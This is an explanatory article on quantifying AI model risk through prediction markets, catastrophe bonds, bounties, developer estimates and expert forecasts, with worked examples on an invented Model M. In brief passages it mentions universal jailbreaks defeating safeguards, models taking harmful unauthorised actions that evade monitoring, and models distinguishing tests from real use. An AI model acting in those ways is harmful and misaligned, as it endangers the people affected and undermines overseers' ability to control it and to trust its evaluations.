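# Estimating the risks of AI models from prediction markets, bounties and other sources

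## What it means to put a number on an AI model's risk

AI risk estimation is the practice of stating in figures how likely an AI system is to contribute to a serious harm, and how large that harm would be. Developers want such figures when deciding whether to release a model, insurers when setting premiums, and governments when writing rules. The practice is new. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. These frameworks typically commit a developer to extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability in an area such as hacking or biology. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that such frameworks measure what a model can do but leave out the harm that would follow. They contrast this with aviation,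 where the American regulator requires that failures grave enough to prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, similarly objects that a worrying score on a test of biological skill does not show how much more likely an attack has become.

Model risk is the probability and size of a stated harm that a particular AI model contributes to within a stated period. Multiplying the probability by the average size gives the expected loss. Both parts matter because few people deciding on a release would treat a 1% chance of losing $5 billion the same as a 50% chance of losing $100 million, even though the expected loss is $50 million in both cases.

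### Harm, period, cause and conditions of release

A risk estimate such as "2%" means very little unless its author states what harm it covers, over what period, what role the model must play in causing the harm, and under what conditions the model is released.

Forecasts that give the same number can define the harm differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median of 46 experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also reports a median of 0.3%, but for an outbreak that causes either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. That figure covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so it is not the chance of an AI-assisted attack.

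Estimates in dollars can also confuse the damage from one large incident with a year's total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper also models cybercrime, and estimates that a publicly available system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. That is 68 times the legal figure, but it could be reached without a single billion-dollar incident. About 73% of it comes from many small losses to phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms.

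A constant risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 3% over ten years, but the risk from a newly released model is unlikely to be constant, because misuse takes time and more people look for weaknesses after release. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simulated a model whose safeguards (refusals, filters and other measures meant to stop it from helping with harm) are suddenly defeated by a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past them on many kinds of forbidden requests. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, since would-be attackers still had work to do. Multiplying the first month's risk by twelve would therefore underestimate the risk for the year.

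For the causal part, Clymer and colleagues compare three worlds: one without the model, one with the model and no safeguards, and one with the model and its safeguards on. The model's contribution, or uplift, is a difference:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded model − risk without the model

Calculating the risk a model adds requires an estimate of the risk without it, which is hard to get. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the experts' forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the supposition that AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The 0.3% was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already included the effect of whatever AI the experts expected by then. The difference of 1.2 percentage points therefore doesn't measure the risk added by AI. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological misuse, as quoted by Anterola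 and colleagues, compares the model with the tools available in 2021. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which every attacker already has some rungs, AI supplies a few more, and others are still missing.

Uplift also differs from contribution, a looser standard that laws and contracts tend to use. If a criminal relies heavily on a model for an attack he would have carried out anyway, the model contributes to the harm but provides no uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) estimated that current AI raised the risk above the baseline in seven of nine attack scenarios but not in the other two. A question worded "to which the model contributes" will therefore usually have a higher probability than one worded "which would not have happened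 without the model".

The conditions of release can move the number furthest of all. Anterola and colleagues ran their cybercrime model for the same system under five kinds of access:

| Access to the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights: anyone can download and alter it | $135.8 billion |
| Public: anyone can send it requests through the developer's interface | $67.9 billion |
| Public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
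| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

By these estimates, open weights are more than 400 times as harmful as vetted access. Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers for each kind of access themselves, did not count the benefit of AI that helps defenders, and scaled everything to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime that could be five times too high or two times too low. The dollar figures are therefore unreliable, but the table is good evidence that a model's risk can't be assessed without specifying its terms of access.

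A model's risk also depends on conditions outside the developer's control. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They put it at 0.4% if AI did so but developers guarded against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. We can't tell from these two estimates how much of the drop is due to the AI safeguards.

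### The chain from attempt to harm

For misuse, the probability of harm breaks into four links:

P(harm) = P(someone attempts it) × P(the safeguards are passed) × P(the model's help suffices) × P(the attempt succeeds)

Each probability is conditional on the links before it. "The model's help suffices" means its answers supply the knowledge or labour the attacker lacked. "The attempt succeeds" covers everything else needed to cause harm of the stated size, such as getting materials and money, evading the police and overcoming the victim's defences. With invented values of 50%, 10%, 20% and 10%, the product is 0.1%. If a universal jailbreak raises the probability of the safeguard link from 10% to 100%, the product rises tenfold to 1%, still limited by the other three probabilities.

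It is easy to forget that the probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. People skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably also better at the remaining steps, so using the average attacker's success rate for the last step makes the estimate too low. Repeated attempts also raise the total risk. If each of *n* independent attempts has probability *p* of ending in harm, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is why Murray and colleagues separately estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The attempts are no longer independent once a jailbreak is published, because everyone can use it to get past the safeguards.

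Splitting a probability into parts doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a corporate network in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities for each phase of the attack gave 8.4%. Mythos Preview fully took over a simulated network in six of ten runs, which gave 60%. They left the sevenfold gap as an open question and used the higher figure for their totals.

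Some of the risk of an outbreak does not come from novices using AI. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices without it. If all the risk came from AI-assisted novices, this fivefold increase in their success rate should have raised the forecast risk of an outbreak about fivefold, but the median forecast rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A natural reading is that the forecasters thought much of the risk came from accidents or from people who don't need AI's help, though they may also have doubted that success at the tasks carries over to building a weapon.

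Harm from a model's own unauthorised actions needs a different chain of probabilities, because no person is attempting to cause harm and there may be no forbidden request for the model to refuse. A workable estimate multiplies the probabilities that the model has enough access to do the damage, that it takes a harmful action nobody authorised, that monitoring fails to stop it, and that the action leads to the stated harm. Murray and colleagues note that such loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline without AI to subtract. The probability that the model takes such an action is hard to measure because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Evidence about jailbreaks is of little use for estimating any of these probabilities.

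### Why loss records cannot supply the number

Insurers price the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but for AI models there is little to count. Murray and colleagues found too few AI incident reports for robust statistics, and add that old reports may be of little use for judging new models. In the insurance literature, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) states that systematic claim histories do not yet exist for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes supplementing "immature actuarial tables" with test results and usage data.

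To be 95% confident that the yearly probability of a disaster is below 0.1%, one would need about 3,000 independent model-years without a disaster, and developers replace their models long before they could accumulate such a record. The years would not be independent either, because a flaw in one of the few models on which thousands of firms depend could harm all of those firms at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independence among the classical conditions for insurance, along with losses being random and limited in size.

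Estimates of losses vary widely even for cybercrime, where records are plentiful. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 and an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Part of the difference is to be expected because the two figures cover different things. Neither figure separates out the losses to which AI contributed.

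Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool here. For example, a die might have a star on one visible face, blanks on two others, and three faces nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is then at least one in six and at most four in six, with a best guess of one in three. An expert asked only for a probability would say "one third", which hides how much is unknown. Lohn proposes also asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. This seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any figure that comes without a range. But people deciding whether to release a model still need a figure, because the release either goes ahead or does not.

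Five kinds of source stand in for the missing records:

- A prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, shows the price at which traders will buy and sell such a contract.
- Insurance and financial markets show what people charge for bearing a loss, which normally includes a risk premium on top of the expected loss.
- A bounty, a reward to outsiders for finding and reporting a defined flaw, shows what flaws people found and, if the organisers keep track, how many hours they spent.
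- A developer's self-reported estimate, often part of the system card that accompanies a new model, shows the judgement of people who have seen the internal tests and have a stake in the release.
- Expert surveys and forecasting panels show the probabilities that informed people state when somebody asks them.

### Telling a good probability from a bad one

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration alone has limited value, because a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

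A proper scoring rule is a payment or score that a forecaster maximises, in expectation, by stating their true probability. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It works as a penalty, so lower is better:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty for a forecast of 5% is 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. A forecaster who believes 5% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475, compared with 0.0491 if she says 1% and 0.0500 if she says 10%. In general, the expected penalty for stating *p* while believing *q* is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. This would not hold if the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome,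 because someone who believes 5% would then do best by saying zero.

The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in forecasts of rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected penalty is only 0.000081 higher than if they had said 0.1%. Detecting a difference that small would take a very large number of resolved forecasts.

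### An invented case: Model M

Model M does not exist, and every figure about it is made up. Its developer plans to offer it to the public through an online interface, with safeguards on. The event in question is an incident costing at least $1 billion, to which Model M substantially contributes, within 12 months of release. The person who must approve the release has five pieces of evidence:

- A prediction-market contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at 4 cents.
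- A catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs, pays 12% a year.
- A bounty ended after 1,000 hours of work with no universal jailbreak found.
- The developer's own estimate is 0.2%.
- The median answer in a survey of experts is 2%.

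## How a prediction market turns bets into a probability

The Week's *Gambling on everything* gives the usual rule that a price of $0.30 means a 30% likelihood. Most people would therefore take the 4-cent price of the contract on Model M to mean a 4% probability. The rule works tolerably well in the middle of the price range, but at 4 cents it can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, partly because of traders' beliefs and partly because of the cost of betting.

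### Trading on an order book

Suppose Ann offers 4 cents for a Yes contract on Model M and Ben offers 96 cents for a No contract. The exchange takes the two payments, which add up to $1, and holds the dollar for the year. It then pays the dollar to Ann if the incident has happened and to Ben if it has not. Ann can gain 96 cents or lose 4, and Ben can gain 4 cents or lose 96. Either can get out early by buying the opposite contract. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers such contracts, explains that when a trader holds both a Yes and a No on the same event, the exchange cancels the pair and pays out the dollar.

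Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket match people like Ann and Ben through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is at 3 cents, one seller offers 150 contracts at 5 cents, and the next seller wants 9 cents. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is 4 cents, so anyone quoting the market will probably say 4%. A trader who believes the probability is 8% buys the 150 contracts for $7.50 and stops, since 9 cents is more than she thinks a contract is worth. The midpoint rises to 6 cents, so a $7.50 purchase has raised the apparent probability of a billion-dollar incident by half. Anyone using such a price should therefore look at the best offers to buy and to sell, and at how many contracts each one covers.

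### The automated market maker

On an obscure question there may be nobody on the other side at all. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a remedy: a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade, while a sponsor covers its losses. The program keeps count of the Yes contracts (*q*<sub>Y</sub>) and No contracts (*q*<sub>N</sub>) it has sold, and feeds them into a cost function:

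C = *b* ln(e<sup>*q*<sub>Y</sub>/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*q*<sub>N</sub>/*b*</sup>)

A trader pays the difference between C after her trade and C before it. The price of the next sliver of a Yes contract is

*p* = e<sup>*q*<sub>Y</sub>/*b*</sup> / (e<sup>*q*<sub>Y</sub>/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*q*<sub>N</sub>/*b*</sup>)

The Yes and No prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*, a sum of money that determines how hard the price is to move. Raising the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ costs *b* ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)).

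With *b* = $100, moving the price from 4% to 8% costs a trader 100 × ln(0.96/0.92) = $4.26. She gets about 73.6 Yes contracts, so she makes $69.31 if the incident happens and loses $4.26 if it does not. If she is right that the probability is 8%, her expected profit is 0.08 × $69.31 − 0.92 × $4.26 = $1.63, which is too little to motivate anyone to study a model's safeguards. A thin market is also cheap to manipulate, because moving the price takes so little money.

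Halving the price from 4% takes 16 times as much money as doubling it. A trader who thinks 4% is too high must spend $69.31 on No contracts to bring it down to 2%, and she gains $2.06 if no incident happens. That is a 3% return over a year, and she could lose her whole stake. An order book has the same problem, because No contracts cost 96 cents there too.

The sponsor's loss is capped. For a market with *n* possible outcomes that opens with equal prices, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum as *b* ln *n*, so a yes/no market with *b* = $100 can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = $69.31. But a sponsor is unlikely to open a market on a rare disaster at 50%. *LOPMM* (2026) derives a general formula, in which the loss is *b* ln(final price / opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurred. With *b* = $100, a market that opens at 4% can therefore lose at most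 $322 if the incident happens and $4.08 if it does not. If the sponsor also believes the probability is 4%, her expected loss is at most $16.79.

The logarithm makes this market maker a proper scoring rule. If the incident happens, each trader receives *b* times the logarithm of the price after her trade, minus *b* times the logarithm of the price before it. She therefore maximizes her expected profit by moving the price to the probability she believes, as long as she doesn't plan to trade again. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presents as the mechanism's main attraction that it works as a scoring rule with one participant and as a market with many.

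### Does the price equal the average belief?

A market price settles where the number of contracts people want to buy equals the number others want to sell. It isn't obvious that this should be the average of their beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, showed that it is, under four assumptions:

1. Each trader is too small to affect the price.
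2. Nobody gains or loses from the event except through the market.
3. Wealth is unrelated to belief.
4. Traders value money logarithmically, so that doubling one's wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one.

Under these assumptions, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* wants *y*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) Yes contracts at price *p*. If this number is negative, she buys No contracts instead. Since demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the mean belief.

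Suppose three traders with $1,000 each believe an event has a 1%, 3% and 8% chance of happening, respectively, an average of 4%. At a price of 4 cents, the third wants about 1,040 Yes contracts and the first two want about 780 and 260 No contracts, so the market clears. But the third trader stakes only $42, while the first has to stake $750 to win about $31, which few people would do. If sceptics hold back, the price will end up above the average belief.

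The second and third assumptions can fail as well. A company that would suffer from an AI incident might buy Yes contracts as insurance, which would raise the price even if nobody thought the incident had become more likely. If the trader who believes 8% had $3,000 rather than $1,000, the price would be 5.6 cents, the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting could improve the forecast if people became rich through past success. That is plausible for elections, but there have been hardly any outcomes on AI disasters that could have made accurate forecasters rich.

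Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected to treating prices as average beliefs at all. His traders also take the price as given and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs, but they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected dollars. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everyone whose belief is above the price spends their whole budget on Yes, and everyone below it spends theirs on No.
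2. At 4 cents a dollar buys 25 Yes contracts, while at 96 cents it buys only about 1.04 No contracts.
3. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the No side must put in $24 for each dollar on the Yes side.
4. A price of 4 cents therefore means that people who believe more than 4% hold 4% of the money, and people who believe less hold the other 96%.

This fixes how much money is on either side of the price, but not how far people's beliefs are from it. The mean belief can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which at 4 cents is 0.16% to 7.84%. It is near the low end if almost everyone thinks the incident is impossible and a few people put it just above 4%, and near the high end if almost everyone puts it just below 4% and a few are certain it will happen. Manski calls prices near zero very informative because the interval is narrow in percentage points. But the ratio of the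 top of the interval to the bottom matters more for estimating an expected loss, and that ratio is 49 at 4 cents, compared with 3 at 50 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that risk neutrality is an extreme assumption, since real people do not bet everything they have on a tiny gap between the price and their own estimate. Gjerstad, in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also traces Manski's result to this assumption and to how traders' beliefs are distributed. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs over ten percentage points and tried several degrees of risk aversion, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief. That seems close enough for elections, and one of their checks on real data used a contract on President Bush's re-election priced at 55 cents. At 4 cents, however, one percentage point is a quarter of the price, and they found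 the largest gaps between price and mean belief at prices near $0 and $1.

### Why low prices are hard to read

Betting against a rare event ties up a lot of money for a small gain, so interest matters. Suppose the exchange pays nothing on the money it holds and a savings account pays 4% a year. A Yes contract costs 4 cents, which would grow to 4.16 cents in the bank over a year, so buying one is worthwhile only for someone who puts the probability of the incident above 4.16%. A No contract costs 96 cents, which would grow to 99.84 cents. Buying one is worthwhile only if the chance of collecting the dollar is above 99.84%, which means the probability of the incident is below 0.16%. Anyone whose estimate is between 0.16% and 4.16% does better to leave the money in the bank.

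A price of 4 cents can therefore persist even if every informed person thinks the true probability is 1%. For Model M, the developer's estimate of 0.2% and the survey's estimate of 2% fall within this range, so the market price is consistent with both.

Interest on open positions removes most of the problem, and some exchanges now pay it:

- Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. When it started the scheme, the rate was 4.05%.
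- Polymarket was paying 4% in March 2026, but only on 13 listed events. These were elections, the removal of national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none was about AI.
- Interactive Brokers pays a similar coupon on the market value of positions. In May 2026 its trading site listed the rate as 3.83% and its Irish site as 3.14%.

At Kalshi's interest rate, if traders can still earn 4% elsewhere, the range of beliefs consistent with a 4-cent price narrows to roughly 3.5% to 4.0%. Interpreting a low price therefore starts with checking whether the contract earns interest.

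Fees and price limits also distort the market's probability most at low prices. With a fee of one cent per contract, buying Yes at 4 cents would be worthwhile only for people who think the probability is above 5%, and buying No only for people who think it is below 3%. In January 2026 Polymarket charged fees only on 15-minute cryptocurrency markets, according to its *Maker Rebates Program*, and those fees were close to zero at extreme prices. Interactive Brokers charges no commission on its forecast contracts, but their prices cannot go below 2 cents, so they could not show a probability as low as the 0.2% that Model M's developer estimates.

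The favourite-longshot bias is the tendency of low-priced outcomes to happen less often than their prices imply. Researchers first studied it in horse racing, where bettors pay too much for long shots. In Manski's model, the bias can arise even when every trader is rational. If traders' beliefs are spread evenly between zero and 4.17%, the average belief is 2.1%, but the market price is 4 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the direction of the bias depends on who trades. People with little fear of risk push low prices up, and very cautious people can push them down. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume comes from sports betting, according to Asterisk (2026), so its traders are probably more like the first group. Together with the cost of tying up money, this suggests that a price of 4 cents is more likely to overstate the average belief than to understate it.

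### How accurate markets have been

Prediction markets have a good record against simple alternatives. Hanson's review reports that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts in 6 of 8 cases, and that the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer than major opinion polls to presidential election results in 451 of 591 comparisons. But opinion polls measure how people plan to vote, not who they think will win, so a fairer test would compare market prices with probabilities given by the traders themselves.

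In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) surveyed psychologists on whether 44 published findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments, then let them trade on the same question. For the 41 replications finished in time, the market was on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases and the survey in 58%. The market's advantage was smaller in *Predicting Replicability*, in which Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects with 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time, but prices and average survey answers correlated almost equally well with the outcomes (0.58 and 0.56).

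People's stated probabilities can be more accurate than market prices if they are averaged well. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade on geopolitical events or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the averages from forecasters working in teams were more accurate than the prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the averages away from 50%. For *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (2019), Jason Dana and colleagues had traders state how likely they thought an event was before each trade. After similar weighting, these stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices, and a combination of the two was more accurate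 than the prices alone.

These results are a reason not to assume that a market price is better than a survey just because money is at stake. They apply only partly to AI disasters, because weighting people by their track records requires enough resolved questions to judge them. Those records are easier to build when outcomes are evenly split, as with the replications, about half of which succeeded, or when questions resolve within months, as geopolitical ones often do. Questions about a catastrophe with a probability near 1% have neither evenly split outcomes nor quick resolution.

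The largest recent test, an analysis in Asterisk, covered all markets from January 2024 to early March 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket, two real-money exchanges. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasts. From about 194,000 markets, the analysis selected 6,797 on potentially useful subjects, of which 5,703 had resolved, and compared their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy. The selected markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since. Too few questions overlapped with those on forecasting platforms for a comparison, so the claim that high-volume markets beat other methods has not been demonstrated.

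One of Asterisk's examples is a contract Kalshi had in December 2021 on whether Germany's Covid cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of the year. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed 35,000. Kalshi's Covid markets averaged only $8,000 in trades each, so the example is a warning about markets with little trading. A single miss proves little, though, since 3% events should happen about once in 33 times.

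Even a long record is limited evidence of whether a market's lowest prices are accurate. Suppose 100 unrelated contracts priced at 4 cents have resolved, and two of the events happened. This suggests a true rate of 2%, but a true rate of 4% would produce two or fewer events 23% of the time. An average Brier score over thousands of elections and interest-rate decisions doesn't solve this problem, because errors of this size barely change the score.

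### What people can bet on or forecast about AI

Asterisk counted 2,821 markets that track risks, mostly geopolitical, with $3.8 billion in trades and a median of $82,000 per market. Trading on AI is much smaller, and most of it isn't about risk. Asterisk found dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume, on which company will have the best model on a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly version by the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Prices in these markets don't indicate whether the winning model is dangerous.

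Questions about safety are easier to find on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The Metaculus user sandman (2025), in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, asked whether outsiders will have tested every leading model for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025 this question and three related ones stood as follows:

| Question | Probability | Forecasters |
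|---|---|---|
| Will any frontier model come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities? | 60% | 49 |
| Will a US federal law, regulation or executive order require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029? | 25% | 114 |
| Will the US government have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028? | 10% | 128 |
| Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026? | Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 4%, xAI 3% | 95 |

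All four questions are about what companies and governments will do, and none is about harm. To estimate model risk from the first question, one would also need to know how much more likely a disaster is when nobody outside the company has tested the model. The low figures in the last row look odd, given that developers already publish tests for dangerous capabilities. The resolution criteria are presumably stricter than the title suggests, so the title alone is a poor guide to what the forecasters were predicting.

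These questions can't yet show whether their forecasters are calibrated on AI safety. The first three will not resolve until 2028 or later unless the events happen early. The deadline for the fourth has passed, but one question about several companies in the same year would be a very small sample.

### AI systems as traders

Software now does some of the trading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder who claimed that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is an anecdote, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results. Tournament results are more modest. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, a Preseen system was in 40th place. Two of the ten leading humans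 from spring were again in the top ten, and so were two AI systems.

Automation has most clearly reduced the time and money needed to research a question. A human professional may need weeks for a question, while a system from the company FutureSearch answered one in five minutes for $8. Such systems can check many small markets that no person would bother with, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they bet on hundreds of markets a week. But $8 is still more than the $1.63 that a trader could expect from correcting the thin market on Model M. A sponsor would have to raise *b* from $100 to about $490 for the expected profit to cover the forecast. Automation also doesn't free the money tied up in No contracts.

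AI traders could also make prices look better supported than they are. Most of these systems add research tools to one of a few leading models, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Traders that rely on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a busy market may contain only two or three independent opinions.

Their record is also weakest on the kind of event that matters here, because tournament questions mostly concern elections, wars and other familiar events that resolve soon. When Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, FutureSearch gave 7% and Preseen 8.8%, close to a human expert's 5–10%. For a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Both probabilities are low, but an expected loss calculated from Preseen's would be more than twice as large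 as one calculated from FutureSearch's.

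## When a market on AI harm gives a misleading price

Thin trading and tied-up money make a low price hard to interpret even when the contract is well designed. A contract on AI harm can also mislead because of what it pays for, who knows the answer and who can influence the outcome. More trading wouldn't fix these last three problems, and would make some of them worse.

### Events after which nobody can collect

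Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2040, and Yes costs 4 cents. A buyer who holds Yes loses 4 cents if humanity survives, and won't be alive to collect the dollar if it doesn't. She therefore can't profit by holding it, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 0.001% or 50%. She might hope to resell at a higher price after alarming news, but the next buyer has the same problem, and the last one is certain to lose. If traders understand this, the price will be close to zero whatever they believe about extinction.

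Smaller disasters cause a milder version of the problem. If a trader thinks there is a 4% chance of an AI-caused war, and an even chance that the exchange would survive it, a Yes contract is worth only about 2 cents to her. She might pay more if she expects to need money badly after the war, so the price can be too high or too low. The contract on Model M mostly avoids this, because an exchange could still pay out after a billion-dollar incident. But the contract pays the same $1 whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so its price doesn't show how large the loss would be.

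One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A borrower who could get money elsewhere at 2% above inflation would break even if the chance of doom were about 35%, while one who had to pay 5.5% elsewhere would break even if the chance were zero. So we can infer the pessimist's beliefs from the terms only if we know the rate at which he could otherwise borrow. An exchange can't easily copy the bet, because it would want the $200 as a deposit, leaving the pessimist with nothing to spend.

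The more practical substitute is a contract on an earlier warning event, such as an AI system causing 100 deaths. The connection to extinction is:

P(extinction) = P(warning) × P(extinction after a warning) + P(no warning) × P(extinction without one)

Suppose the market price implies a 10% chance of a warning event. If the chance of extinction is 5% after a warning and 0.2% without one, the total is 0.5% + 0.18% = 0.68%. Only the 10% comes from the market, and the other two figures are guesses. They may also change with the first, because a frightening incident could lead governments to act and so reduce the later risk. Contracts on warning events can show that some kinds of danger are becoming more likely and which traders forecast them well, but they don't measure the risk of a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

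### Who decides that the model contributed

Suppose criminals already have a working virus and use Model M to improve it. Estimates of the damage run from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, and only the developer has records of the model's responses. Even with all the evidence, informed people could disagree about whether Model M "substantially contributed" to an incident costing at least $1 billion. In 2025, Polymarket's traders disputed whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president counted as a suit, a question that didn't involve cause and effect.

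Traders are betting on what the resolver will announce, which is not quite the same as what happened:

P(contract pays) = P(incident) × P(resolver recognises it) + P(no incident) × P(resolver says Yes by mistake)

If the true risk is 1%, the resolver recognises 60% of real incidents, and there is a 1% chance of a mistaken Yes when no incident occurs, the contract pays with probability 0.6% + 0.99% = 1.59%. More than 60% of the price then comes from expected mistakes. Mistakes can account for most of a contract's price when the event is a rare disaster, even at an error rate that would hardly matter for an election.

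The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, proposed a rule on this problem in June 2026. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* would count ambiguous or overly complex settlement criteria against any contract on crime, terrorism, assassination, war or games. The CFTC wants criteria that are clear, objective and publicly verifiable. That is sensible, but the outcome that is easiest to verify may differ from the harm that matters.

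The best remedy is probably to settle the contract based on a published finding. The contract on Model M could pay if, within two years of the incident, a court, a national cybersecurity agency or the developer states publicly that the attackers used Model M. This would be much easier to settle, but it would no longer test whether the model contributed substantially. The developer would also have some power over the outcome, and the traders' money would be tied up for longer.

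An exchange could therefore list a second contract that pays only if three named experts find that the damage would have been much smaller without the model. If the first contract traded at 3 cents and the second at 1 cent, the gap would roughly show how much the estimate depends on the definition.

### The risk if the model is released

Someone deciding whether to release Model M wants to know the chance of an incident if it is released. The price of a conditional contract seems to estimate exactly that. If the developer releases the model, the contract pays $1 if an incident follows and nothing otherwise. If the developer doesn't release it, everyone gets a refund.

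Developers don't release models at random. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Model M is sound and a 20% chance that it is dangerous. After release, the risk of an incident is 0.5% if the model is sound and 10% if it is dangerous. The developer first runs a private test, which a sound model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, and releases the model only if it passes.

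The chance of a release is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. Of that 80%, only 4 percentage points come from a dangerous model that slipped through, so a released model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Traders who understand all this will price the contract at 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%, or about 1 cent. The risk differs greatly with the reason for the release:

| What the developer does | Chance the model is dangerous | Risk of an incident |
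|---|---|---|
| Releases after a passed test | 5% | 0.975% |
| Releases regardless of the test | 20% | 2.4% |
| Releases after a failed test | 80% | 8.1% |

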